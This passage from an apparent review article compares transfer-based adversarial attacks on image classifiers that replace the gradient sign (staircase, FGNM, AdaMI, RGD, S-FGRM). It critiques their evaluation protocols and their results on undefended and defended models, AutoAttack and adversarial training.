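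The theorem's guarantee also seems to need an additional condition on β. The theorem doesn't require β to be above 0, but if β is 0 and δ is negligible, AdaMI takes sign steps of decreasing size, and with little momentum it would fail on the two-variable example. The paper gives a full proof only for the version without v and argues that existing proofs for adaptive methods extend it.

The most serious weakness is the assumption that the loss is concave. Tao and colleagues argue that the permitted region is small enough to treat the loss as concave "without loss of generality", but a small region doesn't make a function concave. The logits of ResNet-34, their main surrogate, are linear functions of the pixels within each of many small regions. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss is convex within each of these regions, and any concavity has to come from the boundaries between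 them.

Convergence might still be useful as a sign of a stable attack. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, AdaMI raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM. Its step size also doesn't depend on the total number of iterations, so the attacker can stop at any point. But Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points reached very similar losses, which suggests that other attacks may not be able to raise the surrogate's loss much higher than PGD does.

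A higher loss on the surrogate also doesn't guarantee better transfer. The 2023 paper introduced an earlier attack that combined AdaGrad with a different form of momentum. That attack increased the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM but transferred better on only 6 of 12 undefended pairs, and the two attacks' averages were nearly equal (47.7% and 48.1%). Tao and colleagues concluded that solving the optimisation problem more accurately does not necessarily improve transfer.

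### How well AdaMI transfers

In 2025, Tao and colleagues added AdaMI's division to several existing attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 8 and ten iterations. The table gives the average success rate on seven undefended targets, including convolutional networks and transformers, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate. It also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the features of the altered images are more like those of the originals. PGN searches for flat peaks of the loss, and NCS samples the area around the current image.

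| Attack | Success, with the sign | Success, with AdaMI's division | FID, with the sign | FID, with AdaMI's division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 29.2% | 31.3% | 30.3 | 34.6 |
| NI-FGSM | 30.1% | 31.9% | 31.6 | 35.3 |
| Variance tuning | 39.1% | 39.6% | 40.5 | 41.9 |
| PGN | 48.0% | 48.5% | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| NCS | 52.3% | 54.3% | 60.7 | 63.5 |

Success rose in every row, but by at most about 2 points. The three attacks that gained the most also had the largest increases in FID, so larger perturbations may explain part of their improvement. As the earlier example shows, AdaMI's first step can be longer than α, which would make the perturbations larger. PGN is the exception, with a gain of 0.5 points and a slightly lower FID.

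AdaMI's gain over MI-FGSM also depends on the surrogate. It was 3.8 points with Inception v3 but only 0.4 with Swin-T, where AdaMI did worse than MI-FGSM on four of the seven targets. When Tao and colleagues combined three Inception-family networks as surrogates, the success rate on ResNet-101 was 32.2% with MI-FGSM and 32.5% with AdaMI. The largest improvement came on a set of Chinese traffic signs, where perturbations made on ResNet-34 fooled VGG-16 in 23.9% of cases with MI-FGSM and 32.3% with AdaMI.

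Some of the published figures are inconsistent, which makes differences of one or two points harder to trust. For example, the success rate of NCS on MobileNet-v2, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, is 70.4% in one table and 51.5% in another. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that AdaMI's improvement is sometimes marginal. They say this is because AdaMI is designed to maximise the surrogate's loss, while transfer also depends on other factors, such as the choice of loss function.

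## Comparing the attacks on undefended models

Most of the success rates in the last five sections come from similar tests. They use 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs from an adversarial-attack competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Each image has a correct label and a preset target label. The budget is 16. Untargeted attacks take ten steps of 1.6, and targeted attacks usually take 20 steps of 0.8. The usual networks are Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152, each serving as the surrogate in some tests and the target network in others.

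Three of these four networks belong to the Inception family, and perturbations transfer much more easily between networks in the same family. When Zhang and colleagues ran I-FGSM on ResNet-152, it fooled ResNet-101 on 67.3% of images but Inception-ResNet-v2 on only 17.7%. An average over targets therefore depends heavily on how many of them are in the surrogate's family. The gain from a new method can vary less between targets. The staircase added 13.5 percentage points on ResNet-101 and 13.9 on Inception-ResNet-v2.

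A thousand images also limit how small a difference the test can detect. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise, but if their outcomes differ on 10% of the images, the standard error of the gap is still about 1 point, so a 1-point gap could easily be chance. A small gain that recurs across many pairs of networks is more convincing, although all the pairs are tested on the same images.

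Some of the errors behind a low success rate may also have nothing to do with the attack. Wang and colleagues' formula counts every attacked image that the target mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled without the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this by counting only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

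### Settings chosen on the target models

In a transfer attack, the attacker can't see how the target responds, so a realistic test would fix the attack's settings without using the target. Cheng and colleagues instead used the targets to choose K, which controls the step length in the adaptive version of FGNM. They made perturbations on Inception v3 with values of K from 1 to 268,203, at intervals of 500, averaged the success rate over four undefended networks, and chose 120,000. In the main results, they attacked the same four networks with perturbations made on Inception v3.

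The best value for adversarially trained targets was instead 200,000, which makes the steps shorter. An attacker would have to know which kind of model the target is to use the better setting.

Tuning K on the target networks probably didn't inflate the results much. The adaptive version beat I-FGSM by an average of 18.1 points with Inception v3 as the surrogate, and by 19.1 points with the other three networks as surrogates. This is only a partial check, because those three had been among the targets used to choose K, and the images were the same. The fixed version of FGNM has no K to choose, so the problem doesn't affect it.

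Zhang and colleagues chose the number of groups in the staircase in a similar way. They tried powers of two from 2 to 256, and one of the curves they used was for targeted success on Inception v3, which is also a target in their main results. With input diversity, the staircase again helped about as much on another target, adding 13.8 points on Inception v4 and 13.4 on Inception v3. Success on the surrogates also levelled off at about 64 groups, so an attacker could have found this setting without the target.

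*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* followed better practice on one point, since it chose its scaling factor on separate images.

### Unequal steps and unequal computation

Authors often tune the step length of a new method but leave the sign attack's at ε/T. The number of iterations can also favour one attack over another. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) found that MI-FGSM transferred best at an intermediate step. If two attacks peak at different steps, their ranking after five steps may differ from their ranking after ten.

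The paper therefore compares each attack at its best step, chosen by a leave-one-out rule. For each image, it finds the step at which the attack fools the target on the largest share of the other images, then scores the image at that step. This way, no image influences the choice of its own step. But the rule still needs the target's outputs, so it measures what an attack could achieve if stopped at a well-chosen step, which a real attacker might not find.

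The attacks differ even more in computation. With the settings in their original papers, MI-FGSM computes 10 gradients per image over ten iterations, S-FGRM 130 and variance tuning 210. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report the amount of computation. The staircase and FGNM need no more gradients than the sign attacks they modify, so in computation those comparisons are fair.

Wang and colleagues note that several studies test altered images without first saving them as ordinary image files, so the images have fractional pixel values, which a real attacker usually couldn't submit. Saving the images would round these values and erase some of the smallest changes made by graded methods. With 64 groups, for example, a pixel that stayed in the lowest group throughout would return to its original value. This probably has little effect on the attack's success, since these pixels have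 the smallest gradients.

### Replacing the sign helps less with momentum

The staircase and FGNM add much less to attacks that already use momentum. In Zhang and colleagues' targeted tests, the staircase raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM on the held-out network from 3.6% to 3.8%. On ResNet-152, the rate fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. In untargeted attacks across 20 pairs of surrogate and undefended target, the staircase raised the success rate of I-FGSM by 11.2 percentage points but that of MI-FGSM by only 1.9.

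Zhang and colleagues suggest that plain momentum makes the direction of the updates too uniform and slow to adapt. They didn't test this, but their other results are compatible with it. Input diversity changes the gradient at every iteration, and the staircase helped momentum attacks more when they also used input diversity, raising targeted success from 20.4% to 26.2%. When translation smoothing and a different loss function were added to that combination, the staircase raised success from 28.2% to 33.7%. But the 5.8-point gain with momentum and input diversity was only about half the gain with input diversity alone.

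The table gives averages over all 16 pairs of networks, because a single pair can make FGNM look better than it is overall. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, for example, MI-FGSM succeeded on 55.1% of images with the sign, 56.2% with the fixed version of FGNM and 59.0% with the adaptive one, but this is one of only two pairs on which the fixed version beat the sign. The combined attack in the last two rows uses input diversity, translation smoothing and scaled copies of the image.

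| Attack | Sign | FGNM, fixed | FGNM, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| I-FGSM with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 56.6% | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| Combined attack without momentum | 67.0% | 71.6% | 78.7% |
| Combined attack with momentum | 73.4% | 72.8% | 77.7% |

Momentum and the adaptive version seem to provide much of the same benefit. Momentum alone adds 28.9 points to I-FGSM and the adaptive version alone adds 18.8, but together they add only 32.3. In the combined attack, momentum adds 6.4 points with the sign but subtracts 1.0 with the adaptive version. The adaptive version still beats the sign in every row, by 3.4 points in the second and 4.4 in the last.

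The strongest attack on undefended models in these experiments used only input diversity and scaled copies, without momentum or translation smoothing. Its average success rate was 79.3% with the sign, 83.7% with the fixed version of FGNM and 88.1% with the adaptive version. FGNM can therefore add several percentage points to an already strong attack, as long as the attack doesn't use momentum.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the fixed version's poor results with momentum to accumulated gradients so large that most pixels get clipped. Their measurements don't support this, since only 15% of pixel values exceeded the budget at the tenth iteration. The size of the accumulated gradient can't be the cause either, because the fixed version rescales it to the same length at every step. A more plausible cause is that steady steps bring pixels with large gradients to the limit sooner.

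Perturbation size also affects this comparison. With momentum, the fixed version's perturbations were 24% shorter than MI-FGSM's in L2 length, averaged over the four surrogates. The 1.2-point loss in success isn't clearly a failure given the smaller perturbations, but it counts as one when attacks are matched only by budget.

### The same budget doesn't mean the same visibility

A budget of 16 limits the largest change to any pixel but not the total amount of change. The next table shows the success rates for Inception v3 and the size of each perturbation. The sizes are Cheng and colleagues' L2 lengths converted to root-mean-square changes on the 0-to-255 scale, assuming their pixels ran from −1 to 1.

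| Attack | Root-mean-square change | Average success on four targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.0 | 22.5% |
| FGNM, fixed | 4.6 | 32.9% |
| FGNM, adaptive | 8.6 | 40.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 11.3 | 49.4% |
| MI-FGSM with FGNM, fixed | 8.8 | 49.6% |
| MI-FGSM with FGNM, adaptive | 12.2 | 53.5% |

Larger perturbations mostly succeed more often, so some of the differences between attacks may come from size alone. The exception is the fixed version, which succeeds more often than I-FGSM with a slightly smaller perturbation and, with momentum, matches MI-FGSM's success rate with a perturbation 22% smaller.

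L2 size is only a rough guide to what people see, because it doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged. Brightening a whole image by 8 levels has the same L2 size as moving neighbouring pixels alternately up and down by 8. The first leaves the local pattern intact, while the second adds visible grain, especially in a smooth area such as a clear sky. Perceptual measures are designed to capture this difference. The structural similarity index, for example, would penalise the grain much more than the uniform brightening.

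Transfer studies often leave out perceptual measures. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) included structural similarity in its comparison of FGSM, I-FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack on VGG and Inception networks. Zhang and colleagues say that the staircase alters images no more visibly than the sign does, but they give no perceptual measurement. Cheng and colleagues print examples and describe the adaptive version as only slightly noisier. Its perturbations on Inception v3 were 73% longer than I-FGSM's, so a few examples aren't enough to show how visible the difference is.

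Another approach is to reduce the budget until visible distortion is unlikely to explain an attack's success. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses untargeted attacks with a budget of 4 as its main test. It keeps a budget of 16 for targeted attacks, because most of them succeed on almost no images at 4. A method that helps at 16 may help less at 4, because the tighter limit on each pixel leaves far less room for large and small gradients to produce different changes.

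### Rerunning the attacks under one protocol

Researchers have criticised these comparisons for years. Petrov and Hospedales described problems with how others assessed transfer, and Zhao and colleagues later did the same in *Towards good practices in evaluating transfer adversarial attacks* (2022). Shared benchmarks address the problem by running many attacks in the same software. An early one, TA-Bench (*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, 2023), covers more than 30 attacks, including some that retrain the surrogate or train a network to generate perturbations.

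Wang and colleagues' benchmark, published in February 2026, is the more useful one here because it includes several replacements for the sign. It runs 27 gradient-based attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. The table gives average success rates on three convolutional networks and four vision transformers, and ranks each attack by its average over all seven. AdaMSI-FGM replaces the sign with adaptive steps and adjusts the momentum during the attack. MEF searches for broad, flat peaks of the loss.

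| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | All seven | Rank of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 19.6% | 27 |
| Staircase | 37.2% | 15.8% | 25.0% | 26 |
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.5% | 24 |
| tanh method | 45.0% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 23 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 22 |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 54.3% | 25.3% | 37.7% | 19 |
| Variance tuning | 65.0% | 46.7% | 54.6% | 12 |
| S-FGRM | 71.9% | 41.9% | 54.7% | 11 |
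| Gradient relevance attack | 83.3% | 63.0% | 71.7% | 5 |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 86.7% | 1 |

The staircase beats I-FGSM on all seven targets but still comes second to last, behind even the one-step FGSM. It ranks low partly because the benchmark runs it without momentum and most of the higher-ranked attacks change more than the sign function. The result shows that grading alone recovers only part of the transfer that I-FGSM loses by repeating the step.

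Wang and colleagues point out that the tanh method and AdaMSI-FGM, both published after variance tuning or around the same time, do not beat it. They take this as a sign that the comparisons in earlier papers were unfair. But variance tuning computes many more gradients per step, so their own comparison isn't entirely fair either. MI-FGSM is a fairer baseline for both attacks. The tanh method does worse than MI-FGSM, while AdaMSI-FGM does better on every target, by 3.4 points on average. AdaMSI-FGM also changes how momentum works, so its lead can't be credited to the new step alone.

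S-FGRM ranks highest among the methods that mainly replace the sign, but it also averages gradients over nearby points. Variance tuning does similar averaging, keeps the sign, and performs almost equally well. Rescaling the gradient therefore gives no clear overall advantage in this comparison, although S-FGRM probably needs fewer gradients for a similar result.

The benchmark doesn't include FGNM, so it can't be used to check the large gains that Cheng and colleagues report. It also leaves the staircase out of its 300-iteration targeted tests, so its results don't show whether either method keeps its lead over the sign in a longer attack.

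Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks mainly with others of the same type, then testing whether different types work together. The most informative way to test a sign replacement in combination is to put it into a strong attack and change nothing else. In such tests, Han and colleagues' rescaling gained about 2 points, and AdaMI's division gained between 0.5 and 2.

### Vision transformers and newer models

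The size of the gains, and sometimes the order of the attacks, is different on transformers. The staircase adds 8.0 points to I-FGSM on the convolutional networks and 3.5 on the transformers. These are relative gains of 27% and 28%, so the staircase seems to help about equally with both kinds of target, but I-FGSM starts from such a low rate on transformers that the improvement there has little practical value.

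The comparison between S-FGRM and variance tuning depends more on the target. S-FGRM leads by 6.9 points on the convolutional networks and trails by 4.8 on the transformers, so it would have been clearly ahead in a test limited to Inception, ResNet and similar networks. The result may reverse on transformers because gradient magnitudes on ResNet-50 are more informative about other convolutional networks than about transformers. But the two attacks also sample different regions around the image, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of magnitude.

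The attacks that transfer best to transformers combine information from many variants of the image rather than relying on a new kind of step. MEF averages information from a neighbourhood of the image and succeeds on 68.4% of images against ViT, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM. OPS accumulates gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, and reaches 90.6% on ViT and 96.5% on average over all seven targets. The sign and its replacements differ by only a few points, so the choice between them is a minor factor in transfer.

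These figures come from a single surrogate, and its name doesn't specify which weights were used. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a widely used library of image models, has released new weights for its ResNet family. Training with stronger data augmentation made the updated networks more robust, so results reported for "ResNet-50" in two papers may come from networks of different robustness. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights, which would make future comparisons more realistic but harder to relate to older results.

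## Testing the attacks on defended models

Most papers that propose an attack also test it on classifiers defended against adversarial perturbations. Methods that replace the sign often gain more on these models than on undefended ones. If an attacker with full access can easily get past a defence, beating it is weak evidence that an attack would work on a robust model.

### Which defences hold up

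Ensemble adversarial training trains a network partly on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. During training, a network can distort its own gradient in a way that makes single-step attacks look weak. Tramèr and colleagues designed the method to prevent this, since training can't change the gradients of the fixed networks. The usual targets are two versions of Inception v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2 trained this way.

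Other defences clean the image before classification and don't change the classifier. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is a network that tries to remove the perturbation. Random resizing and padding (R&P) changes the image's size and position, which can disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions. HGD, R&P and NIPS-r3 were the top three defences in the 2017 NIPS competition. The neural representation purifier (NRP) is a later cleaning network.

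Adversarial training against PGD changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average, over the training images, of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

PGD approximates the maximum loss for each image, and training then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Feature-denoising networks combine this training with layers that smooth the network's internal features.

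Of these defences, only adversarial training against PGD clearly resists white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues ran targeted white-box attacks with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. I-FGSM produced the target label on only 10.1% of images when attacking three feature-denoising networks, but on essentially every image when attacking a combination of undefended networks.

Ensemble-trained networks are much weaker. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the strongest attack used eight surrogates, two of them ensemble-trained, and succeeded on 87.4% of images, averaged over the eight. Even if it never failed on the six undefended networks, it must have averaged about 50% success on the other two.

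Input cleaning mainly protects against attackers who don't account for it. An attacker with full access can compute the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier, or average it over many random resizings. Input diversity does something similar without access to the target. Black-box attacks can now defeat some of these defences too. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, OPS perturbations made on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled HGD on 98.1% of images and NRP on 92.5%.

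### The staircase on defended models

Zhang and colleagues tested targeted attacks on each of the three ensemble-trained networks in turn. For each target, the surrogates were six undefended networks and the other two ensemble-trained ones, so the attacker had access to models with the same kind of defence as the target. The table shows averages over the three targets. The third attack also uses a different loss function, and the last combines an improved patch-wise attack with input diversity and translation smoothing.

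| Attack | Combined surrogates, sign | Combined surrogates, staircase | Target, sign | Target, staircase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input diversity and translation smoothing | 56.1% | 77.5% | 12.1% | 29.6% |
| With momentum | 46.4% | 66.0% | 14.4% | 25.0% |
| With momentum and a different loss | 59.3% | 75.5% | 19.9% | 32.4% |
| Improved patch-wise combination | 94.1% | 94.3% | 52.7% | 56.7% |

The staircase more than doubles the success rate in the first row but adds only 4 points to the strongest attack. The large gains all come from attacks that often failed even on the surrogates when they used the sign. The patch-wise combination nearly always succeeded on the surrogates with either kind of step, so the staircase had less to improve.

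Unfinished attacks don't explain the whole gain, though. If every attack that worked on the target also worked on the surrogates, then in the first row, 22% of the sign attacks that worked on the surrogates transferred, compared with 38% of the staircase attacks. For the patch-wise combination, the shares were 56% and 60%.

The input-cleaning defences show the same pattern. With all nine networks as surrogates, the staircase raised the first attack's success rate from 23.2% to 50.3% on HGD and from 26.8% to 52.9% on R&P. The patch-wise combination gained only about 2 points, from 76.3% to 78.4% on HGD and from 82.3% to 84.1% on R&P.

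NRP was much harder to fool. The first attack succeeded on 0.9% of images with the sign and 3.9% with the staircase, and the strongest attack succeeded on 28.8% and 31.2%, respectively. These rates are low even though the attacks used the classifier's gradients and lacked only the purifier's. Zhang and colleagues classified the images that NRP had cleaned with an ensemble-trained Inception v3, which was also one of the surrogates.

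Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 12.8 points on defended models. The average gain for the four attacks across all seven black-box targets is about 11.8 points, but the strongest attack gains only 2.9.

The gains also depend on a large budget. On one ensemble-trained Inception v3, the staircase raised the success rate of the first attack from 13.4% to 29.9% with a budget of 16, and from 1.5% to 5.9% with a budget of 8. With a budget of 4, the two versions had success rates of only 0.1% and 0.3%.

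The white-box test on the feature-denoising networks is more convincing, because these networks resist attack and the result doesn't depend on transfer. The staircase raised the success rate from 10.1% to 19.9% for I-FGSM and from 5.7% to 12.0% for MI-FGSM. Input diversity reduced success to 0.8% with the sign and 5.1% with the staircase, so a technique that helps transfer can weaken an attack when the attacker already has the target's gradient.

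This was still a short attack, so a sign attack with larger or more numerous steps might catch up.

### FGNM on ensemble-trained models

Cheng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on the same three ensemble-trained networks, using one undefended surrogate at a time. Each attack had a budget of 16 and ran for ten steps. The table shows averages over the 12 pairs of surrogate and target.

| Attack | Sign | FGNM, fixed | FGNM, adaptive |
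|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 21.8% | 25.2% | 24.1% |
| Input diversity and scaled copies | 35.3% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| With translation smoothing | 55.1% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| With translation smoothing and momentum | 68.6% | 68.5% | 69.6% |

The 22-point gain in the third row is among the largest for any sign replacement. For perturbations made on Inception v3 and tested on an ensemble-trained Inception v3, the fixed version raised the success rate from 31.9% to 55.5%. Adding translation smoothing shrinks the gain, and adding momentum as well eliminates it. On the same pair of models, the full combination succeeded on 67.3% of images with the sign and 66.7% with the fixed version.

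As on undefended models, the fixed version's gains can't come from larger perturbations. In the full combination, its perturbations were about 19% shorter than the sign attack's, averaged over the four surrogates.

The adaptive version did much better than the fixed one on undefended models, but the two are nearly equal on defended models, probably because Cheng and colleagues used a higher K for defended targets. If the gradients were Gaussian, that K would make the adaptive version's first step about 12% shorter than the fixed version's.

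Zhang and colleagues also used a different translation-smoothing setting for defended models, smoothing gradients over a 15-by-15 area instead of the 5-by-5 area they used for undefended ones.

Cheng and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on each ensemble-trained network, using the other two ensemble-trained networks and three undefended ones as surrogates. With input diversity and translation smoothing, the average success rate on the target network was 2.9% with the sign, 13.3% with the fixed version and 17.1% with the adaptive one. The corresponding rates on the combined surrogates were 86.7%, 92.8% and 98.4%. Higher success on the surrogates can therefore explain only a small part of the gain on the target network.

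Adding momentum again reduced the advantage of the fixed and adaptive versions over the sign attack. It raised the sign attack's success rate on the target to 6.0%, but lowered the fixed version's to 9.2% and the adaptive version's to 7.1%.

### Raw gradients against robust targets

The models that Cheng and colleagues attacked do not strongly resist white-box attacks. Yang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer to adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. They generated the perturbations on an undefended ResNet-50, using ten steps. The table shows success rates on three robust ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 16.

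| Robust target | Sign | Raw gradient, clipped each time | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 34.0% | 37.7% | 38.2% |
| WideResNet-50 | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.0% | 26.8% | 27.5% |

On defended models, RGD and the simpler attack that clips the raw gradient at every step both gain 4 to 6 points over the sign attack. On undefended models, clipping at every step made the raw-gradient attack far worse than the sign attack. RGD's hidden perturbation is therefore very important on undefended models, but on defended ones nearly all of the improvement comes from removing the sign.

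With a budget of 8, RGD beat the sign method by less than 1 point on these three networks. On three robust CIFAR-10 networks, it beat the sign method by 0.9 to 1.5 points at a budget of 8 and by 2.8 to 4.0 points at 16. All of these attacks used an ordinary surrogate, and attacks made with a robust one would probably have fooled the robust targets more often.

S-FGRM also succeeds more often on defended models, but most of its gain comes from sampling. A baseline attack that combined momentum with three ways of altering the image succeeded on 67.5% of images across 12 pairs of surrogate and ensemble-trained target models. Adding depth-first sampling raised this to 84.3%, and then rescaling the gradient raised it to 86.4%. Rescaling also added about 2 points on undefended targets.

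### Five defences under one protocol

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues test the attacks on five defences, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. One of the defences, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Another, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

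| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| Staircase | 39.8% | 9.3% | 26.7% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| tanh method | 40.5% | 16.4% | 27.3% | 55.1% | 11.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| Variance tuning | 41.9% | 47.5% | 30.5% | 61.3% | 22.9% |
| S-FGRM | 46.4% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 65.8% | 23.9% |
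| Gradient relevance attack | 49.7% | 73.6% | 43.1% | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

The staircase adds 3.4 points to I-FGSM on HGD and 4.8 on NRP, but only 0.1 on the adversarially trained model, a difference of one image out of 1,000. The tanh method does slightly worse than MI-FGSM on all five defences, as it did on every undefended target.

The adversarially trained model may be a stronger defence than its results suggest. It mislabels 39.7% of images even under I-FGSM, which makes it look like one of the weaker defences, but that figure includes images it would have mislabelled without an attack. Adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers make many such mistakes. Four that Yang and colleagues tested were right on only 52.9% to 72.1% of unperturbed images. Most of the 39.7% may therefore have nothing to do with the attack, which would also explain why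 the first five attacks in the table differ by only 2.2 points on this model.

S-FGRM and variance tuning perform almost equally on undefended models, but S-FGRM leads by about 4.5 points on three of the five defences. Either its rescaling or its wider sampling around the image might explain this lead. Results for the gradient relevance attack suggest that sampling matters more, because that attack also samples a wide area but still steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, and it beats S-FGRM on every defence.

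### AutoAttack and APGD

Transfer results don't show how robust a model is to an attacker with full access. To measure that, researchers mostly use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them. According to the paper that introduced the RobustBench leaderboard, a large study found that AutoAttack lowered almost all of the robust accuracies originally reported for the defences.

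Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, which is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. APGD starts with large sign steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far, so the tester doesn't have to tune the step size. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square patches and needs no gradients.

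Yang and colleagues tested whether raw gradients could improve APGD. In the version that uses cross-entropy loss, they replaced the first two of the 100 steps with RGD steps. They attacked 11 robust models, using a budget of 16 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4 for ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the models.

| Dataset and model | After 2 steps, APGD | After 2 steps, RGD | After 100 steps, APGD | After 100 steps, RGD start |
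|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 24.75% | 21.72% | 9.63% | 9.58% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70 | 22.75% | 21.44% | 16.88% | 16.55% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 44.96% | 43.90% | 40.86% | 40.76% |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 46.58% | 45.72% | 42.73% | 42.73% |

After two steps, the RGD version was ahead by 0.6 to 3.0 points on the 11 models. After 100 steps, its lead was at most 0.33 points and averaged 0.13. The first two steps have little lasting effect because APGD has 98 more to correct them and can shorten its steps as it approaches a maximum.

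Even the small lead may overstate the benefit. Yang and colleagues tuned the size of the RGD steps, while APGD needs no tuning, and they replaced two steps because that number usually helped most. They changed only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so a stronger APGD can lower the model's robust accuracy only by fooling images that the other three don't.

Yang and colleagues tested seven-step attacks on 19 combinations of robust model and budget, and RGD matched or beat the sign attack in all of them. Robust accuracy was on average 0.34 points lower under RGD than under the sign attack, and at most 1.15 points lower.

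Adding different attacks improves the reliability of a robustness estimate far more than removing the sign does. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of robust ImageNet classifiers under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 4. For 11 of the models, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. One WideResNet-50, for example, had an accuracy of 43.7% under PGD and 40.0% under AutoAttack.

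### Adversarial training with raw gradients

A better attack could also produce better training images. Yang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with either PGD or RGD perturbations at a budget of 8, and tested all of them with ten-step PGD.

| Network and training steps | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Clean accuracy, RGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, RGD training |
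|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 5 | 84.4% | 76.4% | 29.3% | 44.7% |
| ResNet, 10 | 79.4% | 78.4% | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| WideResNet, 5 | 89.8% | 86.2% | 37.9% | 52.2% |
| WideResNet, 10 | 80.5% | 86.0% | 48.3% | 52.2% |
| Simple convolutional network, 5 | 86.9% | 82.7% | 26.0% | 42.8% |
| Simple convolutional network, 10 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 43.0% |

These large gains, especially with five training steps, are hard to reconcile with the attack results. In the seven-step test on a robust ResNet-18, the sign attack was only 0.44 points behind RGD after five steps. Such a small difference in attack strength seems unlikely to produce a 15-point difference in training. More likely, the PGD baselines were poor, perhaps because of the step size or another training setting.

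Other PGD-trained networks support this suspicion. The public ResNet-18 that Yang and colleagues used for their seven-step test kept 43.2% accuracy under PGD, while their own PGD-trained ResNet reached only 29.3% or 38.2%. The tests and networks aren't identical, but the baseline seems low. The WideResNet baseline is also odd. Its clean accuracy fell by 9.3 points when PGD training went from five steps to ten, whereas RGD training gave nearly the same result with either number of steps.

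The best RGD result is also unremarkable compared with other robust models. A WideResNet-28 published in 2020 kept 52.6% accuracy under Yang and colleagues' seven-step PGD attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a WideResNet-34-10 with a clean accuracy of 86.4%, close to the 86.0% of the ten-step RGD model. Its robust accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 60.4%, depending on the attack.

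This range shows why a single ten-step PGD test isn't enough. Adversarial training can make a network's gradient less informative, as happened with single-step training, and PGD then overestimates the network's robustness. AutoAttack can detect this problem better because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Until someone tests the RGD-trained networks with AutoAttack and compares them with networks trained with well-tuned PGD, the 3.9-point gain for the ten-step WideResNet remains uncertain, and the larger gains are even less certain.

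### RobustBench and robust classifiers in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and offers many of them for download. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares these models with the most accurate ordinary classifiers, counts 98 CIFAR-10 models for an L∞ budget of 8 and 30 ImageNet models for a budget of 4. The CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, so they include no defences published in 2025 or 2026.

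A fixed test also gives researchers an incentive to design defences around that test. The RobustBench team therefore invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. These attacks are especially useful when there are signs that AutoAttack has overestimated a model's robustness.

Newer defences still rely on adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* combines an addition to the network with adversarial training, and its tests include FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack. Sign steps therefore remain part of training and testing in 2026, and the new method again reduces clean accuracy somewhat.

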